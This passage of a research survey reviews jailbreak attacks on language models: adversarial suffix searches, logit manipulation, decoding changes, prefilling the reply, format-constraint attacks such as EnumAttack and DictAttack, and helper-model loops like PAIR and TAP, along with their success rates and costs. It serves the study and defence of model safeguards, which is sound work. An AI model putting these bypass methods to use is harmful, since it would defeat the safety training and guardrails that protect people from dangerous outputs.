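Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that works on many requests by summing the losses for 25 of them. They added each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. The finished suffix succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. An older algorithm that considered only one position per step reached 35% on Llama 2. Some suffixes also worked on models not used in the search.

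SAA has a similar goal but needs much less information. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) combines a template that tells the model how to structure its reply with a 25-token suffix. The search changes a few neighbouring suffix tokens at a random position and keeps the change only if it raises the log-probability of one agreeing word at the start of the reply. Without gradients to suggest good replacements, the search may need up to 10,000 steps, but each step takes little compute. It also works through an interface that reveals only the 20 most probable tokens.

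Andriushchenko and colleagues saved effort by starting difficult searches from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. With the smallest Llama 2 model, the template alone succeeded on none of 50 requests. Adding random search raised the success rate to 50%, and starting from the earlier suffix raised it to 100%. The standard template never worked on GPT-4o, but a version rewritten for that model succeeded on 72% of requests without the search and 100% with it. An attack counted as successful only if the answer received the highest score from a GPT-4 judge, but the researchers warn that a top score doesn't guarantee that an answer would be useful to an attacker.

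R2D2, a model trained to withstand GCG, held up fairly well against the standard template with a searched suffix, which succeeded 12% of the time. A prompt that instead included an example of a harmful exchange for the model to imitate succeeded 90% of the time without any search. R2D2 had learned to resist a request followed by a strange suffix, but this protection didn't carry over to a prompt with a different structure.

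### What jailbreak prompts change inside a model

All these experiments compare a model's inputs with its outputs. In *JBShield*, Shenyi Zhang and colleagues studied what happens inside five open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion weights. They wanted to know whether a model fails to detect the harm in a jailbreak prompt, or detects it and complies anyway.

Their method assumes that a model represents a broad idea, such as harmfulness, as a direction in its activations. To find that direction, they paired harmful prompts with harmless ones at random and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, at a chosen layer of the network. They subtracted one set of activations from the other for each pair:

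$$d_i = e(x_i^{\text{harmful}}) - e(x_i^{\text{benign}})$$

The researchers then used singular value decomposition to find the single direction that best accounts for all these differences, and named it the "toxic" concept. To interpret it, they used the part of the network that turns activations into logits, and listed the vocabulary tokens whose logits the direction raises most. They repeated the procedure with jailbreak prompts in place of plain harmful ones to see whether a similar direction appeared. They also compared jailbreak prompts with plain harmful prompts to find what the jailbreak had added, which they called the "jailbreak" concept.

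For plain harmful prompts, the toxic concept in Mistral-7B was associated with words such as "caution", "warning" and "disclaimer". Several kinds of jailbreak prompt, including those from GCG, PAIR and DrAttack, gave much the same words for this concept. The jailbreak concept was associated with "sure" for SAA, PAIR and DrAttack, and with "understood" for the hand-written prompts. Shenyi Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models recognize the harm in a jailbreak prompt, but that the prompt also adds a stronger signal that pushes them to comply.

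This is close to what competing objectives would predict, but not every attack fits. For Puzzler, the toxic concept yielded mostly meaningless fragments. It favoured "decode" as well as "unfortunately" for Base64, and "translate" as well as "sorry" for Zulu, so the model may have been responding to the unusual form of the prompts as much as to their harm. The oddest result is that GCG's jailbreak concept contains no word of agreement, even though the attack is designed to produce one.

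The method has other weaknesses. Two prompts paired at random differ in topic, length and style as well as harmfulness, and any of these could affect the direction. A jailbreak prompt also differs from a plain request in many ways, so some direction would separate them even if it had nothing to do with compliance. Changing the activations provides better evidence. When the researchers strengthened the toxic concept and weakened the jailbreak concept, the average ASR fell from 61% to 2%. This suggests that the directions do influence the reply, although that figure comes from changing both together. It is not yet known whether much larger models work the same way.

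### Input attacks on the models of 2026

Developers have replaced nearly all the models in these experiments, so the old success rates are weak evidence about current models. For FAR.AI's more recent *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested flagship models from four companies in June and July 2026, using requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

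The researchers started with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. They avoided copying public prompts word for word because companies tend to block those. Twenty-three of the techniques are core strategies that carry the harmful request, for instance by presenting it as a gap in a document for the model to fill. Another 21 are additions, such as a persona or an appeal to authority. Seventeen are transformations, which encode the text or turn it into an image, and the remaining 6 are follow-up messages with fixed wording.

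Timm and colleagues call a complete attack a variant. Each variant has one core strategy, any number of additions, at most one transformation and sometimes a follow-up. More than 100 million variants are possible. The team tested 1,500, of which a program assembled 1,000 at random and an experienced tester chose 500.

Every variant was first tested on eight requests in each of the five domains. If it worked on at least half of them for a given model and domain, it was tested on 24 new requests with the same pass mark. Variants that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 requests for that domain, and those that worked on at least 75% counted as "universal" jailbreaks. Half of the requests were technical questions that didn't mention a harmful purpose, and the other half made the purpose clear.

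The results split the four models into two pairs. The last column shows how many of the 360 requests got a harmful answer at least once in ten tries without any jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Plain requests answered, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 1 |
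| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused plain requests as reliably as GPT-5.6 Sol did, but nearly half of the expert's variants jailbroke it in at least one domain. Tests using only plain requests would not have shown this difference between the models.

The expert's variants did far better than the random ones, but mostly by exploiting the same weaknesses. Across the ten combinations of domain with Grok or Gemini, expert variants tended to do well where random variants did, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert relied on a small set of effective techniques, while the random variants often included techniques that made no difference or reduced the success rate. Expert variants were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

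Success also depended on the domain. Random search yielded no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models, and the expert's variants yielded none on Grok 4.5. A jailbreak in one of the other domains costs an estimated $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, allowing for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming a result.

Guardrails probably explain part of this pattern. All four services blocked at least 80% of the plain biological requests before the model generated anything. Claude Fable 5's service blocked every plain request in every domain, so its score measures the whole service and not the model alone. But blocking requests in advance can't be the only effective protection, because GPT-5.6 Sol's service let through nearly all the plain chemical requests and the team still found no universal chemical jailbreak.

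An answer counted as a success only if three automated evaluators agreed that it complied, was relevant and contained enough harmful detail. Compared with human reviewers, the evaluators wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those rates applied equally to every variant, a variant would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. Grok and Gemini therefore probably have more universal jailbreaks than were counted. Even a model with a score of zero may be vulnerable to variants that work on many requests, but too few to reach the threshold.

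*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found similar resistance with a different measure. It counted individual successes, which at least four of five judge models had to confirm. Encodings, ciphers, split requests and role-play templates succeeded in no more than 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts on each of the two models. These were ready-made techniques, unlike the ciphers that expert testers had developed against Anthropic's safeguards. The study also found that sustained automated attacks could still break the models and that persuasive rewording could still succeed.

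Timm and colleagues left out any attack that repeatedly revises a prompt according to how the target responds. That excludes GCG and PAIR and, by the same definition, SAA. Such a search is affordable for a few requests but too expensive for thousands of combinations, which is why they left these attacks out, though they note that the attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore apply to prompts fixed in advance. They also sent the variants as ordinary chat messages, so the benchmark didn't test attacks in which the attacker controls how the reply is generated.

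## Attacks that manipulate the output

Suppose a model given a harmful request would begin its reply with a refusal with probability 0.95, an agreement to help with probability 0.04, and something else with probability 0.01. An input attack would have to reword the request to change these probabilities. An output attack can instead block the refusal without changing the request. The remaining probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1, so the probability of agreement rises to 0.04/0.05, or 0.80.

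With the refusal openings ruled out, the model is now likely to begin by agreeing, although the logit for agreement is the same as before. This works because safety training had made agreement improbable but not impossible. The numbers in this example are invented, and a real refusal can begin in many ways, some of which an attacker may fail to rule out.

### Changing the logits

Someone who runs an open-weight model can change its logits after the network computes them and before the system picks a token. At a temperature of 1, adding an amount $b$ to a logit multiplies that token's weight in the softmax by $e^b$. In the example, refusal is about 24 times as likely as agreement, so adding about 3.2 to the agreement token's logit would make the two equally likely. Setting a logit to plus infinity forces the token, and setting it to minus infinity excludes it.

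EnDec, short for "enforced decoding", dates from October 2023. In *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, Hangfan Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) concluded that safety training doesn't prevent the misuse of models that anyone can download, because whoever controls the generation process can steer it directly. *Strategic Deflection* (2025), which proposes a defence against logit manipulation, also links the rise of more direct attacks to the spread of open-weight models.

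JailMine automates the choice of which logits to change. Yuxi Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Logit Suppression Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety Alignment*, call the tool VulMine, but the classification uses its older name. They first measured how much an agreeing opening affects replies, using 100 harmful requests and five open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. On average, 6.4% of replies to the plain requests were harmful. Adding an agreeing word after the request raised this to 25.0%, and adding a full sentence that agreed and restated the request raised it to 31.4%. Four stock patterns, such as an apology or a statement of inability, covered 99% of the models' refusals.

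The tool uses both findings. It first forces the target model to begin its answer with a sentence that agrees to the request and restates it. For each of the next five tokens, it excludes tokens that typically open a refusal and picks at random from the highest-scoring ones left. Repeating this step produces up to 2,000 candidate openings for each request. A separate model ranks the candidates, and the target continues them in order until a judge accepts an answer as harmful and relevant.

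On 520 AdvBench requests, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 95.7%, compared with 4.9% for the plain requests. Forcing the agreeing sentence alone gave 68.5%, and excluding refusals alone gave 52.5%. Combining them helped most on the two Llama 2 models, where neither method alone exceeded 38% but the full attack reached 96%.

Yuxi Li and colleagues report much lower success rates for GCG and PAIR on the same Llama 2 models, but their own attack, JailMine, could try many openings per request and stop at the first success. The same judge stopped the search and decided the score, so any mistake in the attack's favour counted as a success. JailMine's high rate is good evidence that harmful answers remain available in these models, but weaker evidence that it is better than the other attacks. Its use of a ranking model and a judge also makes it hard to defend the classification's entry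 of "none" for attacker assistance.

The researchers imagine an unusual attacker who downloads a model, adds a small patch that changes its logits when certain prompts appear, and republishes it as an improved version. Developers who build on the patched model inherit the behaviour without knowing it. The weights are unchanged, so comparing them with the original weights would not reveal the patch.

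The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) groups attacks that read a model's logits with attacks that change them, calling both "logits-based". Some of its examples use the logits to write a better prompt, as SAA does, which makes them input attacks. Others act on the output, including a "weak-to-strong" attack that modifies the target's token predictions.

### Changing the decoding settings

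Temperature and cut-offs give an attacker less control. In the example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of refusal from 0.95 to 0.76 and raises the probability of agreement from 0.04 to 0.16. Refusal is still the most likely opening, but the chance of at least one agreement in ten independent tries rises from 34% to 82%. A strict cut-off that keeps only the highest-scoring opening has the opposite effect, making the model refuse every time.

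In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2024) attacked 11 open-weight models by varying only the decoding method and its settings. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that the attack's 89% success rate came from choosing the best of 392 answers per request.

A later test on the smallest Llama 2 chat model found success rates of 54.9% on one set of harmful requests and 84.3% on another. These rates are high for a model that almost never answers a plain harmful request on the first try. The new settings probably explain only part of the increase, since Nguyen and colleagues also got apparent successes from Llama 2 just by asking repeatedly. Changing the settings makes unusual replies more frequent but doesn't control their content, so the attacker also needs a way to pick out the useful ones. Very high temperatures also produce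 incoherent text.

### Writing the opening of the reply

With prefill, the attacker writes the first words of the reply and leaves nothing about them to chance. Let $x$ be the request and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ the tokens of the reply. In normal use, the system samples every token from the model's distribution, given the request and the reply so far. In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the first $k$ tokens, written $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and sampling begins with the next one:

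$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ shows why this matters. It is the probability of the answer's first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\, P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

To continue the example, suppose a reply that opens by agreeing goes on to give a harmful answer 90% of the time. An ordinary request then gets a harmful answer 3.6% of the time (0.04 × 0.9). An attacker who writes the opening removes the 0.04 factor and succeeds 90% of the time.

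GCG tries to produce the same opening indirectly, by searching for a suffix. *Sockpuppetting* (2026), which combines prefilling with searched suffixes, notes that most chat windows don't let users write outside their own turn, so the attacker needs either an interface that allows changes to the chat format or a copy of the weights. Some vendors used to offer prefill to paying developers but have since withdrawn it.

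Wang, Chen and colleagues found in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks* that a simple, readable snippet at the start of the output was much more effective than the elaborate, often unreadable text that other researchers had put into prompts.

### Safety training that acts on the first few tokens

A common explanation for these results is that safety training mostly changes how a reply starts. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They used 330 harmful requests to study 7-billion-weight models from Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma families. Each family includes a base model, which has only been pretrained, and a chat model with safety training.

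The chat models' refusals were as uniform as those in the JailMine study. Llama 2 opened its reply with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time, and Gemma used a single phrase 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues then prefilled the base models' replies with refusal phrases of this kind. The share of requests that drew harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for the Llama 2 base model, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma's, depending on the phrase.

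A base model has had no safety training, so it must have learned from ordinary text that instructions seldom follow a refusal. Safety training can use this pattern by making the opening of a refusal likely. The rest of the refusal then tends to follow, so there is little benefit in training the model to change anything later in the reply.

To see whether it does, the researchers took harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo and fed them one token at a time to the base and chat models. At each position, they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

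$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p$ is the chat model's distribution and $q$ is the base model's. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. If a base model refused with probability 0.10, agreed with 0.80 and did something else with 0.10, its divergence from the chat model in the running example would be about 2.0. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on, when the chat model's predictions were fairly close to the base model's.

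With the first five tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, Llama 2 completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time. The rate rose to 51.5% with ten tokens and 57.0% with 40, so the first five accounted for most of the effect.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training leaves this gap. First, people who write example replies don't naturally write one that starts giving dangerous instructions and then refuses. Second, when developers train a model on its own replies, it almost never produces a harmful opening if it has already learned to open with a refusal, so training rarely corrects what comes after a harmful opening.

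The best evidence for the explanation comes from filling the gap. The researchers trained Llama 2 further on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal, together with ordinary harmless exchanges. This also helped against attacks that the examples didn't contain:

| Attack on the Llama 2 chat model | ASR before extra training | ASR after extra training |
|---|---|---|
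| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied decoding settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The smaller improvement against GCG suggests that factors other than depth also matter. A GCG suffix stays in the context, so it can still change the model's predictions throughout the reply.

Shallow training may also explain why a little fine-tuning (further training by a user) undoes a model's refusals. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. The first few tokens of the reply changed most.

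Even "shallow" safety training has some effect after the opening of a reply. With 40 harmful tokens already in place, 43% of Llama 2's completions weren't harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies at each position, averaged over three models. Between positions 20 and 100, a standard form of preference training scored 3.3 and a staged version scored 9.0, so training can have a much stronger effect deep in a reply than the standard method does.

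The model's activations also seem to retain information about harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies and examined the activations at those points. These activations separated harmful replies from harmless ones, more clearly the longer the reply had run. Activations at the reply's own tokens separated them much less clearly. This fits Shenyi Zhang and colleagues' finding that jailbreak prompts leave signs of harm in the activations even when they get an answer.

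### Prefill attacks on 50 open-weight models

Llama 2 was old by 2026, and developers had had time to respond. In February of that year, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reported a much larger test of 23 prefill strategies on 50 open-weight models. The test used 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

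An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote most of the prefills. Each strategy had five versions per request, for a total of 115 attempts per request. For comparison, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. Two judge models scored the answers without seeing the prefills, and an attempt succeeded only if both found the answer strongly helpful to the harmful aim.

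The table gives the results for the largest recent models. The first and last columns count a request if any of its 115 attempts succeeded. The middle column covers only the strategy that worked best on each model, with five attempts per request.

| Model | Plain requests | Best single strategy | Any of the 23 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 74% | 96% |
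| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 9% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1% | 32% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prefill in the reasoning | 1% | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning left empty | 30% | 91% | 100% |

The most informative rows are those for models that rarely answered plain requests. Kimi-K2-Thinking went from 9% to 100% with a prefill, using the same requests and number of attempts. DeepSeek-R1 already answered many more plain requests, so a prefill had less refusal to overcome. The headline count of 50 models has the same problem, since it includes 13 base models that developers hadn't trained to refuse. Most of those answered nearly everything without a prefill, so their results are weak evidence about jailbreaks.

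A success rate based on the best of 115 attempts also gives the judges many chances to make a mistake. The plain requests are a partial check, because the judges had just as many chances there and found almost no successes for some models. But the judges could still be more easily misled by the kind of text that prefills produce. Struppek and colleagues read some of the answers and found a few false positives and false negatives, but they didn't check whether the harmful information was correct.

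An agreeing word is often not enough. Across the six models, with GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning left empty, a generic phrase of agreement worked on 19.6% of requests. A phrase that also named the subject worked on 47.1%. The opening that GCG aims for also restates the request. The best strategy imitated a message from the system operator and worked on 73.7%. Prefills that garbled the text, such as by reversing words, did poorly.

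Larger models weren't generally safer. In one family of reasoning models, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, the attack success rate rose with model size, from 70% for the smallest to 84% for the largest.

### Prefilling a model that reasons first

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before their final answer, so an attacker can prefill either one. Struppek and colleagues prefilled the start of the reasoning for most of these models. The harmful material then usually appeared in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. They still counted these cases as successes because the material was usually well organized and often took the form of instructions or code. A service that hides the reasoning would show only the refusal.

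Qwen3-Next Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B resisted this attack best. GPT-OSS typically reasoned briefly about why the request was not allowed, then refused. But when the researchers left the reasoning stage empty and prefilled the final answer, its resistance disappeared. Even without a prefill, emptying the reasoning stage raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer from 1% to 30%. Much of this model's safety therefore seems to depend on reasoning about the request before answering.

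Prefills designed for a particular model could also overcome much of the resistance. For each of the two models, the researchers wrote a prefill that imitated the model's usual reasoning about whether a request is safe. The success rate was 92.2% on GPT-OSS-120B and 54.8% on Qwen3-Next Thinking, and it rose to 83.8% on Qwen3-Next Thinking when they also cut the reasoning short. They say they put little effort into refining these prefills, so the resistance measured with generic prefills probably overestimates what a determined attacker would face.

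Skipping the reasoning can make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96.2% of a set of mathematics problems, but its accuracy fell by between 10 and 54 percentage points under nearly all the generic prefills that left the reasoning empty. It fell by only 4.8 points under the prefill designed for that model. Qwen3-Next lost little accuracy under most prefills. A harmful request that depends on recalled facts may not need much reasoning, and Struppek and colleagues didn't test technically complex harmful requests.

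They also compared prefilling with editing the weights to remove refusals. Both succeeded about equally often when the attacker could use every prefill strategy. Which approach gave better answers depended on the model. A judge preferred the prefilled answers in 86.9% of comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B, but preferred the edited model's answers in 85.8% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

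### Using a required format to control the reply

A format constraint can have much the same effect as a prefill. It can force exact text into the reply by permitting only one token at each step, however low the model's logits for those tokens, and then let the model generate what follows. Unlike a prefill, which can fix only the beginning of the reply, a format constraint can fix text at several points.

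*Exploiting Prefix-Tree in Structured Output Interfaces for Enhancing Jailbreak Attacking* (Yanzeng Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) introduces AttackPrefixTree (APT), which uses the output format to block refusals. It is designed for services that reveal nothing about the model's internals. The attack collects the openings of the model's refusals and of possible harmful answers in a tree, then uses them to build the format rules. This resembles the opening example, except that the attacker doesn't know in advance what to rule out. Some of the 0.20 that went to "something else" might be a refusal in new words, which the attack would also have to find and block.

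The number of queries therefore grows with the length of the output. Yanzeng Li and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier methods. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues dispute that the attack works in practice, because two programs it is supposed to run on don't support the type of rule it needs. This objection is to the implementation and leaves open whether blocking refusals through a format would work with other software.

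EnumAttack instead forces the model to output specific text. The format contains a field whose only permitted value states the harmful request, followed by another that agrees to it. When the model reaches a field it can fill freely, its reply already contains the request and the agreement. The user's prompt can be entirely harmless. Researchers at Robust Intelligence, a security company, had already in 2024 described a similar weakness in OpenAI's structured outputs. Their post, hosted by Cisco, reports a 4.25-fold increase in ASR on a test set called SORRY-Bench.

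DictAttack splits the request between the prompt and the format so that neither states it. The model has to put the parts together before it can answer. DrAttack also relies on the model to reassemble a divided request, but it keeps all the parts in the prompt.

### How well the format attacks worked

Shuoming Zhang and colleagues tested five closed and eight open-weight models with requests from five benchmarks, though they did not run both attacks on every model with every benchmark. They used GPT-4o to judge the answers and counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained specific harmful content, not merely if the model didn't refuse. In the results below, the researchers added no guardrails, but the vendors' own protections remained in place.

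EnumAttack succeeded on 96.4% to 100% of requests to GPT-4o, depending on the benchmark, compared with 1.2% to 33.9% for the plain requests. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, it succeeded on 81.2% to 95.8%. The researchers also ran the attack on Llama 3.1 with two programs for serving models and two for enforcing formats. It worked with every combination, so the weakness doesn't come from a bug in one program.

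The paper's main results are for DictAttack on four leading models of 2025. Its ASR, averaged over the five benchmarks, was 94.3% on GPT-5, 94.7% on GPT-OSS-120B, 97.5% on DeepSeek-R1 and 99.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. As with Base64 on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack did worse on less capable models because they were less able to work out the disguised request. Its average ASR was 86.4% on GPT-4o-mini, which sometimes failed to reassemble the request. On the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, DictAttack succeeded on only 24% of 50 requests, while EnumAttack, which needs no reassembly, succeeded on 84%.

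The attack worked on the models tested, but it is unclear how much the format contributed. The paper gives no success rates for plain requests to the four leading models, and DictAttack disguises the request as well as constraining the reply. AutoDAN-Turbo, which uses only the prompt, did nearly as well when no extra guardrail was present. It uses language models to develop and store jailbreak strategies, and it reached 96.0% on GPT-4o with AdvBench, against 99.8% for DictAttack. PAIR and TAP reached 11.5% and 24.4%.

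The harmful answers were also detailed. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues scored each attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro by multiplying its success rate by the average of how convincing and how specific its answers were. DictAttack scored 0.98 out of 1, AutoDAN-Turbo 0.87, TAP 0.23 and PAIR 0.10.

### What the format does to the probabilities

To see how the attack affects refusals, the researchers examined the next-token probabilities of Phi-3.5-MoE, an open-weight model from Microsoft. They sorted likely tokens by whether they begin a refusal, lead to a safe answer or lead to a harmful one, then added the parts of the attack one at a time.

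The probability of refusal was nearly 100% for the plain request, and adding only an agreeing opening made little difference. Requiring a structured reply cut that probability by about half. With the full EnumAttack, direct refusals disappeared, but safe continuations were still very likely. Harmful tokens became the most likely only after the researchers added a system prompt. When they also forced the model to continue from harmful text written by a weaker model, the five most likely continuations were all harmful.

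Shuoming Zhang and colleagues conclude that once an attacker controls the opening, the model continues as if it had no safety training, but their case study suggests a more gradual change. Safe continuations were still likely after the refusal disappeared, and harmful ones became dominant only after several additions. The case study covers one model and very short stretches of text, so it illustrates how the attack can work but not how often each step matters. The format alone also had an effect, which suggests that models learn to refuse mainly in ordinary prose. Mismatched generalization predicts this kind of gap.

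### Disclosure and newer models

The researchers informed OpenAI and Google in early 2025. They also told the maintainers of XGrammar, a widely used program for enforcing formats, who acknowledged the weakness. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI or Google had changed inside their services in response.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the newest closed models in the published tests. The researchers excluded a preview version of Gemini 3 because they considered previews too unstable, and Claude because, they wrote, its public interface didn't offer the necessary kind of format constraint. Their results therefore don't give success rates for the closed models of late 2026. FAR.AI's tests of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used ordinary chat messages, so they don't provide those rates either. The evidence on prefilling is somewhat more recent, but it comes from open-weight models, whose users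 can always control the output on their own machines.

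## Help from people and from other models

Attacker assistance can be human, LLM or none. These values identify who or what helps with an attack, but the resources that help requires vary widely among attacks with the same value.

### What the attacker pays

A person can write a jailbreak with only a chat window and no technical knowledge. The main drawback is the time it takes. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey et al., 2023) describes the work as creative, slow and hard to scale. Copying a published prompt avoids that work, but developers have probably seen the prompt too.

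Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested three well-known prompts that give the model a persona, allowing five queries for each of 100 harmful requests. None worked on GPT-4o, and only one worked on Claude Sonnet 4, for a single request. Sending each request five times without a persona did better, with seven successes on GPT-4o and five on Claude. Luo and Han suggest that developers have trained newer models to resist fixed personas. If so, these prompts may now make a refusal more likely.

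An attack with no assistance uses a fixed procedure or an algorithm instead of a human writer. Converting a request to Base64 takes moments, while SAA's search for a suffix can take thousands of queries. With LLM assistance, the attacker pays for a second model and a person has to write its instructions, but the model can then work unattended.

In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues counted the tokens used by the target and any helper model in 13 attacks on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table shows seven of these attacks, with the attack success rate (ASR) on the same model. GPTFuzzer is an earlier version of LLM-Fuzzer.

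| Attack | How it produces prompts | Tokens per request | Seconds per request | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttacker | Fixed template that looks like a coding task | 889 | 15 | 57.5% |
| MultiJail | Translation | 1,827 | 106 | 47.0% |
| DrAttack | Helper splits up the request | 13,734 | 283 | 15.5% |
| GPTFuzzer | Helper varies existing templates | 15,959 | 121 | 23.0% |
| PAIR | Helper rewrites the prompt after each failure | 74,162 | 112 | 37.0% |
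| ActorBreaker | Helper plans a conversation | 81,789 | 336 | 68.0% |
| SAA | Random search for a suffix | 444,005 | 668 | 97.0% |

CodeAttacker and SAA, which used the fewest and the most tokens, both run without a helper model. Dividing tokens per request by the success rate gives roughly 1,500 tokens per success for CodeAttacker, 200,000 for PAIR and 460,000 for SAA. SAA used six times as many tokens as PAIR per request, but only a little more than twice as many per success, because it succeeded more often. These figures come from one small model. If a model resisted an attack completely, the number of tokens per success would be infinite.

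### PAIR's loop

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses one language model, the attacker, to write prompts for another, the target. Chao and colleagues mostly used Mixtral, an open-weight model, as the attacker. The attacker's system prompt specifies the harmful content to obtain and suggests an approach, which can be a logical argument, an appeal to authority or role-play. It also includes examples and explains why each might work.

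The attacker writes a candidate prompt. The target answers it, and a judge model reads the prompt and the answer and returns a score of 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure. The search ends if the score is 1. Otherwise, the program adds the prompt, answer and score to the attacker's conversation history, and the attacker assesses what to improve and writes a new candidate. The target has no such history, so it receives every candidate as the first message of a new chat.

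Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel for each request and stopped each one after three rounds, for a maximum of 90 queries. They found that many short exchanges generally worked better than a few long ones. The first prompt in each exchange can't use feedback, so up to 30 of the 90 queries just try different openings.

PAIR found jailbreaks for 73 of 100 harmful requests on Gemini Pro and 48 on GPT-4, but only 4 on Llama 2 and none on Claude 2. Each successful jailbreak of Vicuna took an average of 34 seconds and cost less than three cents.

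The judge affects the search as well as the final score. If it wrongly accepts an answer, the search ends with a useless prompt, and if it misses a success, the attacker keeps revising a prompt that has already worked. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and answers. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, at 88%, but wrongly accepted 16% of the failures. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, which wrongly accepted only 7% but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. PAIR may therefore have succeeded more often than its results indicate.

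### Branching and pruning in TAP

PAIR tries one prompt at a time in each line of attack. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends it into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a search that explores several revisions of the same prompt.

In each round of TAP, the attacker model writes several variations of each current prompt. An evaluator model then discards the variations that seem unlikely to obtain the harmful content. The remaining prompts go to the target, and the evaluator scores the answers. If no answer is a jailbreak, TAP keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

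Mehrotra and colleagues had the attacker write four variations of each prompt, kept up to ten prompts after each round and allowed up to ten rounds. A round that starts with ten prompts can produce 40 candidates. The first pruning step removes many of these before they reach the target, but the evaluator still has to assess all of them.

TAP succeeded on 90% of requests against GPT-4, using an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. In tests against GPT-4 Turbo, removing branching lowered the success rate from 84% to 48%. Removing pruning changed the success rate by no more than 12 percentage points but nearly doubled the number of queries.

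### Other jobs for a helper

PAIR and TAP use helper models to write prompts and judge the results. As Shenyi Zhang and colleagues describe it, MasterKey also uses a helper model to write prompts, but first trains it on a collection of jailbreak prompts. The training requires data and computing power, though the attacker can reuse the finished model.

LLM-Fuzzer uses a helper model to vary templates written by people. The name comes from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that this approach needs to start from working jailbreaks, whereas TAP doesn't.

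AutoDAN also varies prompts, but it searches with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the better candidates from a population, then combines and alters them to make the next generation. It does this with both sentences and words, and a language model helps produce the variations. That model has a smaller role than the one in PAIR, which determines how the prompt changes after each failure.

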